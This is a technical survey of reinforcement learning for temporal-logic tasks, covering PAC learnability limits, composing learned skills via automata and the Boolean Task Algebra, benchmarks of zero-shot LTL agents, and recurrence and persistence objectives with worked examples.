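The usual standard for a learning guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return, after finitely many samples of the environment, a policy whose probability of satisfying the task is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

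Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a formula of linear temporal logic is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. Neither unbounded "eventually" nor unbounded "never" is finitary.

The proof uses two environments that a learner may be unable to tell apart. In both, the agent starts in state g and has two actions, each of which usually leaves it in g. In one environment, the first action leads to h with a small probability p, and the second leads to q with the same probability. In the other, the actions are swapped. To satisfy "eventually h", the agent must keep choosing the action that can lead to h, which succeeds with probability one. Always choosing the other action never succeeds.

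Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. After N samples, this is still the case with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and then no learner can have a better than even chance of choosing well in both environments. A failure probability of at most δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least 22 samples if p is 0.1, at least 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be even smaller, no fixed number of samples is enough.

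A learner whose task is "never q" fails on the same pair of environments. The right action avoids q forever, but always choosing the wrong action eventually leads to q with probability one, however small p is.

A deadline removes the difficulty by making rare events unimportant. Suppose the task is to avoid q for 100 steps, and ε and δ are both 0.05. If p is below 0.0005, even the wrong action leads to q within 100 steps with probability below 0.05, so either choice is good enough. If p is at least 0.0005, 4,605 samples of one action are enough to identify the right choice with probability at least 0.95. The learner can therefore stop after that many samples without knowing p.

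To cover every formula that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues show that each one has a run whose verdict is never settled. The run can circle without reaching the goal of an "eventually" task, or without the accident that a "never" task forbids, and a later visit or accident would reverse the verdict. They build a pair of environments around such a run, with a rare exit that changes the verdict. For the converse, they turn a finitary task into a reward problem with a fixed number of steps, for which a PAC algorithm already exists. They also ran several existing learning algorithms and found that rarer transitions required more samples.

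Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Their definition of PAC requires a limit N on how many times a learner outputs a policy that is not close to optimal. They consider an environment with two actions that both appear to be safe forever. In one variant, the first action has a tiny chance of causing an accident at each step, and in another, the second action does. No policy is close to optimal in both variants. But if the chance is small enough, the learner probably sees no accident in its first 2N + 1 steps and behaves the same way in both. To stay within the limit in each variant, at least one of its policies in that period would have to be close to optimal in both, which is impossible.

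The underlying difficulty is that a tiny error in a probability can completely change the long-run outcome. An action that keeps a robot safe with probability 0.999999 per step looks almost identical to a perfectly safe one, but if the robot repeats it forever, an accident will happen with probability one.

These results limit the advantage of "never" guarantees. Permitted-action sets make safe skills easy to combine, but they are computed from a model that includes every possible transition. A learner that has to discover the transitions itself may not yet have seen the rare slip that makes an action unsafe.

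Later work restores PAC guarantees by giving the learner more information. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume the user can supply a bound on the *ε-recurrence time*, the number of steps after which, under any memoryless policy, a run has almost certainly settled into a set of states it will never leave and has visited every state in that set twice. Their algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as a sure success, to encourage exploration. It stops when its current best policy uses only well-tested actions within the recurrence time. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time and the usual quantities.

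A user who does not know the recurrence time can calculate an upper bound from the smallest non-zero transition probability, but the bound may be far too high. For the nine-cell grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound that Perez and colleagues prove is about 130 million steps at ε = 0.05. The true recurrence time is below 30 steps, because a memoryless policy on nine cells soon stays in one cell or repeats a loop.

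Another option is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. If reaching the goal at step k scores 0.9ᵏ, two runs that agree for 29 steps differ by less than 0.05, so discounting works like a soft deadline. A temporal formula scores only 0 or 1, so it meets the condition only if its verdict is always settled within some fixed number of steps, which makes it finitary.

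A learner can also do without a guarantee that holds by a known time. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for "eventually reach the goal". At stage k, the algorithm assumes that the smallest non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it uses 1/2ᵏ as both the tolerance and the failure probability. If the true minimum is 0.001, the assumption is correct from stage 10 onwards. The tolerance also eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best and next-best deterministic memoryless policies, so any such policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail.

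The algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies, but when this happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so the algorithm cannot detect whether it has happened yet. An engineer who stops training after a fixed number of samples still has no PAC guarantee for the skill, unless the task has a deadline or more is known about the environment.

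## Tasks that finish: co-safety formulas in reinforcement learning

Most systems that combine learned skills accept only co-safety formulas, whose success nothing later can undo, often joined with a requirement to avoid something.

Such tasks suit reinforcement learning because success happens at a definite step, when a program can give a reward and end the episode. The program needs only a finite automaton that reads the labels of the cells the robot enters to recognise that step. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses a *reward machine*, an automaton that also gives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task.

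LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead feeds the formula to a neural network. After each step, the system rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done. "Reach the charger and after that the goal" becomes "reach the goal" at the charger, and then "true" at the goal, which earns the reward. This works only for co-safety formulas, as Abate and colleagues explain. "Reach the charger again and again" stays the same after every visit, so it never becomes "true" and the agent never earns a reward.

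"Always avoid" is a safety requirement, not a co-safety one. But if the episode ends at the goal, only the run up to that point counts, so G ¬hazard ∧ F goal in effect becomes ¬hazard U goal. A robot that keeps running after reaching the goal also needs a way to stay safe, such as parking.

### From a formula to two skills

Consider the task "a, then b, avoiding c". On the nine-cell grid, a could be the charger, b the goal and c the stairwell. As a formula, the task is

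¬c U (a ∧ (¬c U b)).

Its automaton has four states. The table shows where each label leads, assuming that no cell has more than one label. In an unlabelled cell, the automaton stays in its current state.

| Automaton state | Robot enters a | Robot enters b | Robot enters c |
|---|---|---|---|
| before a | after a | before a | failed |
| after a | after a | done | failed |
| done | done | done | done |
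| failed | failed | failed | failed |

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, show how to derive a safety condition and a progress condition from each automaton state. The robot must avoid any label that leads to a state from which "done" is unreachable. Any other label that changes the state counts as progress. In "before a", the robot must therefore reach a while avoiding c, and in "after a" it must reach b while avoiding c. If the formula required the robot to avoid c only on the way to a, "after a" would have no safety condition.

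Satisfying the formula thus requires two *reach-avoid* skills, one for each unfinished state of the automaton. Running one after the other is guaranteed to satisfy the formula if three conditions hold. Each skill must reach its target from every allowed start state without entering c. The first skill must stop when it reaches a. The handover condition must also hold, meaning that the robot begins in an allowed start state of the first skill and every state where that skill can stop is an allowed start state for the second.

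If the skills succeed only almost surely, so does the sequence. If they succeed with lower probabilities, the probabilities multiply along the chain. To switch skills at the right moment, the program must also read the labels correctly. Most methods assume it can, although *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) studies agents that have to learn what the labels refer to.

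The handover condition concerns particular states, and the label a may be too coarse to distinguish them. Abate and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms. Each room contains a parcel, one also has a hammer and the other a wrench, and one-way conveyor belts lead into the rooms. The agent is given one of two tasks, either to fetch a parcel and then the hammer or to fetch a parcel and then the wrench. Both tasks begin with "get a parcel", so an agent that considers only its current subgoal cannot tell which room to enter and succeeds at most half the time. An agent whose input described the whole remaining formula soon learned the best policy.

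If the transitions are known, an engineer can narrow the first skill's target to the states labelled a from which some policy can still reach b while avoiding c. In the two-room example, the target becomes "a parcel in the room with the hammer".

An automaton records that something has happened but does not check whether it is still true. Suppose a is picking up a key and b is opening a locked door. If the robot drops the key on the way, the automaton remains in "after a", but the robot can no longer open the door. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *behaviour tree*, which keeps rechecking whether each subtask is still complete. If a completed subtask is undone, the tree penalises the agent and directs it back to that subtask. A solver also checks, in a symbolic model of the environment, that the agent can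 finish the whole task without undoing any completed subtask. On the paper's hardest group of tasks, agents trained this way succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, compared with at most 70% for the baselines.

### SPECTRL and the graph of subtasks

SPECTRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds tasks from reach-avoid pieces. Its four constructions are "achieve b", "do this task ensuring b", "do this task, then that one" and "do this task or that one". The example formula becomes "achieve a, then achieve b, ensuring not c". SPECTRL allows "and" within a condition on a single state but not between tasks, so to require visits to both a and b in either order, a user has to write "a then b, or b then a".

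DiRL, which the same group presented in 2021, turns a SPECTRL formula into a graph. Each node is a set of states, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one set to another. A sequence in the formula becomes a path through the graph, and a disjunction becomes a choice between paths. DiRL learns a policy for each edge and searches for the path with the best chance of success.

The handover can fail if a node contains states from which the next edge is impossible. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a robot that must pass through a middle region, part of which is a trap. Their system, AutoSpec, identifies where the learned policies fail and narrows the regions, adds a waypoint or finds a detour. For example, it can separate the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure and train the next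 policy only on the successful ones. In a test that isolated this repair, the success rate rose from 40% to 80%.

Any run that satisfies a formula refined by AutoSpec provably also satisfies the original formula. The proof doesn't establish how often a policy will produce such a run. In experiments on randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60%. It could not help another learning algorithm, LSTS, on a similar task. LSTS spread its exploration over all the edges and never completed some of them, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from.

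### The Boolean Task Algebra

DiRL needs a policy for every edge, and a new formula may require new edges. The *Boolean Task Algebra* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) is designed to construct policies for new tasks from learned ones without further training.

The algebra covers tasks in which the agent travels to an *absorbing* goal, meaning one that ends the episode. All tasks share the same deterministic environment and the same rewards along the way. They differ only in which goals give a high final reward.

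An ordinary value function gives the best total reward achievable from each state, but not which goal that reward comes from. This is too little information for combining tasks, because values of 1.8 for one task and 1.7 for another don't show whether a single goal serves both. The algebra therefore uses an *extended value function*, which gives a value for each goal the agent might pursue. A large penalty for ending at any other goal keeps these values separate.

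As an example, suppose three objects are 2, 3 and 5 steps away. Each step costs 0.1, a wanted object pays 2 and an unwanted one pays −0.1. Object 1 is a blue ball, object 2 a blue box and object 3 a red box. "Get something blue" wants objects 1 and 2, and "get a box" wants objects 2 and 3. The extended values at the starting position are:

| Task | Object 1, blue ball | Object 2, blue box | Object 3, red box | Best choice |
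|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything wanted | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | object 1 |
| Nothing wanted | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | object 1 |
| Blue | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.6 | object 1 |
| Box | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | object 2 |
| Blue and box (minimum) | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.6 | object 2 |
| Blue or box (maximum) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | object 1 |
| Not blue | −0.3 | −0.4 | 1.5 | object 3 |

For "and", the algebra takes the lower of the two values in each column, and for "or" it takes the higher. For "not", it adds the values for "everything wanted" and "nothing wanted", then subtracts those of the original task. For the red box, this gives 1.5 + (−0.6) − (−0.6) = 1.5. The agent then heads for the object with the highest value. The composed values are exact because the best route to an object is the same in every task and only the final reward changes, which the three operations handle correctly.

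However, the algebra's "and" differs from a conjunction of "eventually" tasks. "Blue and box" means F (blue ∧ box), which requires a single object that is both. F blue ∧ F box would also allow the agent to visit the blue ball and then the red box, but here the episode ends at the first object. "Not blue" means ending at an object that isn't blue, so staying away from blue objects isn't enough. Only "or" matches the temporal formula, because F blue ∨ F box is equivalent to F (blue ∨ box).

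A conjunction of tasks can also be impossible to satisfy. If only the ball completes one task and only the red box completes the other, taking the minimum gives all three objects negative values. The agent then goes to the ball, whose value is the least negative. Its policy is optimal for the combined rewards but does not satisfy the conjunction, so an engineer has to check that the tasks share a goal the agent can reach.

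### Adding time with Skill Machines

Nangue Tasse and colleagues extend the algebra to tasks with several stages. Suppose a robot has learned to go to a button and to a cylinder, and now has to do both in that order without entering a blue region. It cannot just reuse the two skills, because either may take it through blue if that is the shortest way. Learning a separate skill for every requirement is impractical, because even with three labels there are 256 Boolean conditions that a task might require the robot to reach and 256 that it might require the robot to maintain.

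The solution is to include part of the history in the goal. Each skill records which constrained labels have changed since it started. An extra action lets the agent stop, and the goal it has reached consists of the labels that hold at that moment and the record of changes. "At the button, having avoided blue" and "at the button, having driven through blue" are now different goals, so the algebra can select the first and reject the second.

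A *skill machine* assigns one of these combined skills to each state of the task's automaton. For "button, then cylinder, never blue", it first runs the skill for reaching the button without touching blue. Reaching the button changes the automaton's state, so the machine switches to the skill for reaching the cylinder without touching blue, and neither skill needs further training.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that a skill machine completes its task and respects the constraints, provided that each move has only one possible outcome and the necessary goals are reachable. The reachability assumption covers much of what the handover condition requires, because it rules out cases such as a one-way door behind the button that puts the cylinder out of reach. They describe the resulting behaviour as near-optimal and use further reinforcement learning when they need an optimal policy.

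### Two base tasks are enough, until chance intervenes

The original algebra required the agent to learn several base tasks and build the others from them. The number of base tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so 16 goals require four base tasks, plus one task in which every goal is wanted and one in which none is.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, June 2026) proved that the additional base tasks are redundant if moves have deterministic outcomes. The table above shows why. Each value for "blue" matches the one for "everything wanted" if the object is blue, and the one for "nothing wanted" if it isn't. The same is true of every other task, so an agent can work out the set of wanted goals with ordinary set operations and then copy the values it needs from those two tasks. It still has to learn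 how to reach each goal, because both value functions contain a separate entry for every goal.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues noticed this pattern in 2022, and Skill Machines used it to reduce training. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof turned it into a general method and tested what it saves. In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both their method and the original method found optimal policies, but theirs needed less training. In a game where the agent collects coloured shapes from screen images alone, the original needed fewer training iterations per value function but more in total. In tests with Skill Machines, success rates were about the same whether or not the agent learned additional base tasks, and copying values was faster than computing minima and maxima.

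Random outcomes break the result. To show this, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct an environment with one starting state and a separate action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set leads to each of its goals with equal probability, and costs 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. A wanted goal pays 1 and any other goal pays nothing. With two goals, the values are:

| Action | Cost | Value if only goal 1 is wanted | Value if both are wanted |
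|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to either, at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Each of the three possible wanted sets has its own best action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, each with a different best action, so 20 goals give 1,048,575 sets. The algebra misses the random action because it evaluates one goal at a time. Whichever goal the agent is pursuing, the random action may end at the other and incur the penalty, so taking the maximum never selects it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that, in the worst case, no method that picks the best value from a small collection of policies can always be optimal.

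In this example, if both goals are wanted, going to goal 1 earns the agent less reward but still guarantees success. A small change to the example puts success at risk too. Suppose one action leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with probability 1/2 each, and another leads to goal 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck. If actions don't reduce the reward, the penalty makes the algebra select the second action, even though the first is certain to satisfy "goal 1 or goal 2".

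Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also made the robot slip in a wrong direction in the grids with rooms, with a probability of up to 0.5, and retrained it for each probability tested. Both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became common. The original method fell faster, perhaps because "not" combines the errors of three learned value functions. This difference did not appear in the image-based game.

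### Agents that follow unseen formulas

Other systems train one neural network on many random formulas, then give it new ones. The guarantees for such agents are mostly measured success rates. *SpecRLBench* compares five of these systems in three settings: a grid of letters, a robot driving among coloured zones, and a robot arm that must touch some regions and avoid others. It tests each system on formulas of the kind it trained on and on formulas unlike any in its training, with 500 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, first for familiar and then for unfamiliar formulas.

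| System | What its policy receives | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the remaining formula | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals chosen by a search | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | a summary of the automaton | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | a whole sequence of subgoals | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
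| GenZ-LTL | only the current subgoal | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

LTL2Action almost never satisfied an unfamiliar formula, while GenZ-LTL performed almost as well as it did on familiar ones. Even when a long formula is new, its subgoals are usually familiar, so a policy that receives one subgoal at a time has less to generalise. GenZ-LTL also treats "avoid" as a hard constraint. On unfamiliar formulas in the zones, it broke a safety requirement in 1% of runs, compared with 13% for DeepLTL and 40% for LTL2Action.

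In the grid of letters, success fell steadily for LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL as the formulas grew from 2 to 10 goals to visit in order. Success also fell when the agents had to avoid more letters on the way. Even GenZ-LTL completed fewer tasks, although it still had the fewest violations.

GenZ-LTL's high scores depend on an environment where reaching one subgoal rarely makes the next one impossible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a version of the coloured zones where all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. GenZ-LTL's success rate was between 0.49 and 0.65 on three tasks that required planning around this, compared with at least 0.92 on five other tasks. The paper's own system, StructLTL, gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals and scored between 0.92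 and 0.94 on the same three tasks. GenZ-LTL can be good at reaching each subgoal and still reach one in a way that rules out the next, like the robot that fetched a parcel from the wrong room.

Jackermeier and colleagues also tested agents on new combinations of familiar conditions. They trained the agents in a simulated warehouse on subgoals that combined at most two conditions, such as carrying a crate while in region B. On six tasks that combined three, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. StructLTL represents each subgoal as a short logical formula, whereas DeepLTL lists every combination of labels that satisfies it, and the list grows quickly.

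Large automata cause a different problem. DeepLTL builds the whole automaton and lists the paths through it before acting. Abate and colleagues tested it in the grid of letters on tasks whose automata averaged about 1,070 states, and it failed to choose an action within ten minutes. Their own system builds automaton states only as the robot reaches them, usually about seven per run, and completed 91% of the tasks. LTL2Action, which also avoids building the automaton in advance, completed 12%.

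Controlling several robots at once remains difficult. When *SpecRLBench* used policies trained for one robot to control several, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs if each robot had its own task, but in only 69% if the robots had to be in certain regions at the same time. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) coordinates the robots with a central planner. It proves that every plan the planner returns satisfies the formula and that, if such a plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search continues. The proofs do not cover the learned policies that carry out the plan, for which there are only measured success rates.

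### Training for a single formula

Agents have trouble with safety requirements even when they train on the exact formula they will face. Manganaris and colleagues compared three methods on a simple moving point, a simulated quadcopter and a four-legged robot, training each method separately for every task. One method, the Logical Options Framework, learns a skill for each subgoal and discourages unsafe steps with a penalty of 1,000. Its success rate was 76% to 100% on tasks that involved only reaching goals, but 0% to 15% when there was also a region to avoid.

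Their own algorithm completed 60% to 100% of the finite tasks with a region to avoid. It learns to predict the lowest safety margin the robot will have over the rest of the run, and allows only actions for which that prediction is positive. Predicting the total future penalty instead reduced the average success rate on safety tasks from 75% to 5%. A single violation fails the task, so the lowest margin is easier to learn and closer to what the formula requires.

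They also prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions and training continues forever. The proof does not cover the tests, in which the robots had continuous states and trained for five million steps. The 60% success rate came from the moving point, on a task where it had to avoid a region only until it reached its first goal. The standard deviation across five training runs was 54.8 percentage points, which means that three of the trained policies succeeded every time and two never did.

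## "Again and again" and "from some point on": recurrence and persistence

A co-safety task ends when the robot completes it, but a patrol or a delivery service has no final step. Such jobs require recurrence, GF a ("at a again and again"), or persistence, FG a ("from some moment on, always at a"). Both classes are closed under "and", but their skills combine differently. A robot can alternate between two recurrence skills forever, but to satisfy two persistence goals it must eventually stay where both hold.

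### Taking turns

Suppose an engineer has trained one policy for GF a and another for GF b, and that from every state in some region R, each policy reaches its own goal and never leaves R. If the robot follows the first policy until it reaches a, then the second until it reaches b, and keeps alternating in this way, every run that starts in R visits both goals infinitely often.

The proof is by induction. The first turn starts in R, so it ends at a after finitely many steps, with the robot still in R. The second turn therefore ends at b, again inside R. In the same way, every later turn ends, and there are infinitely many turns. If the policies reach their goals only almost surely, each turn has probability zero of lasting forever. There are countably many turns, so the probability that any of them lasts forever is also zero. A success probability below one is not enough. If each turn succeeded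 with probability 0.99, 100 turns in a row would succeed with probability 0.37, and infinitely many with probability zero.

The combined policy needs one bit of memory to record which of the two policies is active. The proof relies only on each policy reaching its goal once from every state of R, so skills trained for "eventually a" and "eventually b" would also work.

The robot has to switch skills when the current one succeeds, not after a fixed number of steps. In the earlier example of the line from −10 to 10, suppose a is at the left end, b is at the right, and each skill keeps pushing against the wall once it arrives. If every turn lasts 19 steps, the robot reaches a in every round but always turns back at position 9, one step short of b. Turns of 20 steps work because no crossing takes longer.

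Turn-taking also fails if one policy leaves the region for good. Suppose a hall contains both a and b, and a second b is behind a nearby one-way door. A policy for GF b may well go through the door, since it can stay at the second b forever. GF b still holds, but the policy for a can never reach a again. A shield that keeps the robot in R would block the door, but the policy for b would then have to learn to use the b in the hall.

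### Persistence needs a common place

FG a and FG b together mean FG (a ∧ b), because if each condition holds permanently from some moment on, both hold from the later of the two moments. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms. The left room has a radio signal but is damp, and the right room is dry but has no signal. One policy satisfies "from some moment on, always a signal" by settling in the left room, and another satisfies "from some moment on, always dry" by settling in the right room. Alternating between the policies can give the robot a signal again and again and keep it dry again and again. But no switching rule can satisfy both persistence tasks, because the robot is always in a room that violates one of them.

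If there is also a third room that is dry and has a signal, the conjunction becomes achievable. But each policy can meet its own condition without going there, so switching between them may never reach it. The engineer has to compute the largest controlled invariant set in which both conditions hold, then train a policy to reach it. Sharpless and colleagues similarly prove that, for deterministic systems, the best value of FG a is the best value of reaching a state from which the robot can always keep a. The two conditions must overlap somewhere the robot can stay, so the third room wouldn't help if its floor were a conveyor belt that carried the robot out again. Once the robot is in a suitable set, it can switch freely between any policies that keep it there.

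The mixed task FG a ∧ GF b requires the robot to eventually stay where a always holds and keep visiting b without leaving. So and colleagues rewrite it as F G (a U (a ∧ b)), which means that from some point on, a holds without a break and b keeps recurring. If a is "has a signal" and b is "at a charger", the robot needs a charger in a room with a signal. It also needs a charging skill that stays in range on the way, because if the skill took a short cut through a room without a signal, every trip would interrupt a and FG a would fail.

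*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends the strategy templates of Anand and colleagues to systems that involve chance. A persistence template lists moves the policy may take only finitely often, and a recurrence template lists moves it must keep taking, so the two can conflict. If the only charger is in the right room, the move through the door from the left room is on both lists, and the engineer has to compute a new template.

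They also propose a policy that takes the restricted moves at random and lowers a move's weight each time it takes that move. They argue that the policy therefore has probability zero of taking such a move infinitely often, but this is wrong for the two rooms. Suppose that at the door the robot either stays, with weight 1, or leaves, with a weight that starts at 1 and halves after every exit. After n exits, the robot leaves at each opportunity with probability 1/(2ⁿ + 1). That probability stays the same until the next exit, so the robot is certain to leave again, after 2ⁿ + 1 opportunities on average, and it therefore leaves infinitely often. Halving the weight at every opportunity, whether or not the robot leaves, would fix this, because the probabilities of leaving would then have a finite sum.

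### When either goal will do

GF a ∨ GF b is the same task as GF (a ∨ b), so the robot can satisfy it without choosing between the goals in advance. FG a ∨ FG b is stricter than FG (a ∨ b). If the robot keeps moving between the damp room, which has a signal, and the dry room, which doesn't, it always has a signal or is dry, but neither condition holds permanently from any point on.

To satisfy a persistence disjunction, the robot must therefore eventually commit to one option for good. As with other disjunctions, it can commit at the start if outcomes are certain, but it may have to wait if they depend on chance, as in the gamble between two exits. *Model and Objective Separation with Conditional Lower Bounds* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) accordingly treats whether some policy satisfies "a or b" almost surely as a separate question from whether some policy satisfies a almost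 surely or some policy satisfies b almost surely. The two questions have the same answer in systems without chance.

### Where a run settles: end components

In a finite Markov decision process, these cases all come down to where the robot spends the rest of its time. An *end component* is a set of states, with at least one action kept in each, that meets two conditions:

- No outcome of a kept action leaves the set.
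- Using only kept actions, the robot can get from any state in the set to any other.

The first condition makes the set controlled invariant, and the second makes it connected. On the nine-cell grid, the eight border cells form an end component. So does the goal cell with the single action "stay".

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2008) explain in *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* that, under any policy, the states a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability one. If the robot takes an action in some state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action almost surely occurs infinitely often too. The set of states visited infinitely often therefore contains all those outcomes, and the robot keeps travelling between the states in that set.

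A policy can satisfy a task almost surely exactly when it can reach suitable end components with probability one. The task determines which components are suitable:

| Task | A suitable end component contains |
|---|---|
| GF a ∧ GF b | at least one a-state and at least one b-state |
| FG a ∧ FG b | only states where a and b both hold |
| FG a ∧ GF b | only a-states, including at least one where b holds |
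| GF a ∨ GF b | at least one state where a or b holds |
| FG a ∨ FG b | only a-states, or only b-states |

Suppose a hall has one-way doors to two rooms, one with a charger and the other with a parcel desk. The robot can visit the charger infinitely often with probability one by choosing the first door, or the desk by choosing the second. No end component contains both, so every policy has probability zero of visiting both infinitely often. If the robot tosses a coin to choose a door, each task has probability 1/2, but their conjunction still has probability zero. If the doors opened both ways, the hall and the rooms would form a single end component, and the robot could visit both infinitely often by alternating between them.

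The union of two end components that share a state is also an end component. For recurrence, an engineer therefore needs to check only the largest ones, because adding states to a component doesn't remove the states that must recur. For persistence, a large component may include a forbidden state while a smaller one inside it does not, so the engineer has to delete the forbidden states first and then look for end components in what remains.

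If there is a suitable component, some policy works, but alternating between the two trained policies may not, since each may fail in parts of the component where it was not trained. Chatterjee and Henzinger describe a policy that needs no training once the component is known. It chooses uniformly at random among the kept actions and almost surely visits every state of the component infinitely often. It therefore satisfies any number of recurrence tasks without memory, but it can be as slow as choosing by coin toss on the line from −10 to 10.

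Randomness can't always replace memory when a process has infinitely many states. *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) constructs a process in which a policy with one bit of memory satisfies a single recurrence task with probability at least 1/2, while every memoryless policy, even a randomised one, does so with probability zero.

### The Reach-Avoid-Loop equation

Taking turns requires a known region R. For deterministic systems, Sharpless and colleagues characterise it with value functions. Let a(x) and b(x) be scores that are non-negative exactly when state x is at the corresponding goal. Let V_a(x) be the value of the whole task when a is the next goal, and V_b(x) its value when b is next. Then

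V_a(x) = max min{a(xₜ), V_b(xₜ₊₁)},

V_b(x) = max min{b(xₜ), V_a(xₜ₊₁)},

where each maximum is over all plans from x and all times t. In words, the robot should reach a at a moment from which it can go on to b, and reach b at a moment from which it can go on to a. With N goals there are N such equations in a cycle, and the order of the goals doesn't matter. If the robot must also avoid something, each minimum includes the lowest safety margin on the way. The region R consists of the states where the true value is non-negative.

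V_a and V_b depend on each other, so the equations may have more than one solution. Suppose a goal scores 1 and every other state scores −1. Setting both values to −1 everywhere solves the equations, because a V_b of −1 keeps V_a at −1 and vice versa, even if the robot can go back and forth between the goals forever.

When the system has finitely many states, the true value is the largest solution to the equations. One can find it by starting both values at infinity and applying the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, the values measure how well the robot can do if it has to make k more visits in turn. Sharpless and colleagues prove that these values converge to the true value for unlimited visits, although they consider the procedure impractical for large problems.

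With infinitely many states, the limit can be wrong. Suppose a van at a depot can either load one parcel per step or leave for good, after which it delivers one parcel per step until it runs out. For every k the van can make k deliveries, so its value at the depot stays at 1 in every round. But it can't make infinitely many deliveries, because it either leaves with finitely many parcels or loads forever and delivers none. Sharpless and colleagues also claim convergence for infinite systems with finitely many actions, but the van is a counterexample with only two actions. Their proof finds an infinite run along which further visits always remain possible, and loading forever is such a run even though it never makes a delivery.

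To obtain an equation that suits learning, they add a discount factor γ. Without a safety requirement, their *Reach-Avoid-Loop* equation for the first goal is

V_a = (1 − γ) a + γ max{min{a, V_b⁺}, V_a⁺},

where V⁺ is the best value available one step later. The maximum compares counting a visit to a now and going on to b with continuing to head for a. The equation for V_b swaps the two goals. Repeated updates converge to a single solution from any initial guess, which the undiscounted equations don't ensure.

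Sharpless and colleagues also claim that this solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1, but the solution to the printed equation does not. Suppose the robot stays at a, where a scores 1, and b is behind a locked door. The equation becomes V_a = (1 − γ) + γV_a, so V_a is 1, the highest possible value, for every γ below 1. The true value is −1. The error comes from the first term, which rewards being at a whether or not the robot can then reach b. Replacing a with min{a, V_b⁺} in that term would address this, but then the updates might not converge.

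The equation can also undervalue a successful robot. With a single goal, it reduces to V = (1 − γ)a + γV⁺, a discounted average of the scores. If a robot has to drive round a loop of four cells, one of which is the goal, this average approaches −0.5, although the robot keeps returning to the goal forever and the true value is 1. In a grid example with several goals, Sharpless and colleagues observe that discounting selects shorter loops.

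To act on the undiscounted values, So and colleagues apply their timer to each goal in turn, so the policy can't put off the next goal forever. They prove that taking turns this way is optimal under the same assumptions as for a single goal.

### Discounted rewards for visits

Ordinary discounted rewards cause a different problem for recurrence. Suppose a robot can either follow a loop that passes a charger every ten steps or try a door. The door is equally likely to lead to a charger where the robot can stay forever or to trap it in an empty room. Only the loop satisfies GF charger with probability one. But with a reward of 1 for each step at a charger and a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 10.5 and the door 50. For "eventually", a discount factor closer to 1 could correct any particular case, but it doesn't help here because the door remains worth about five times as much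 as the loop.

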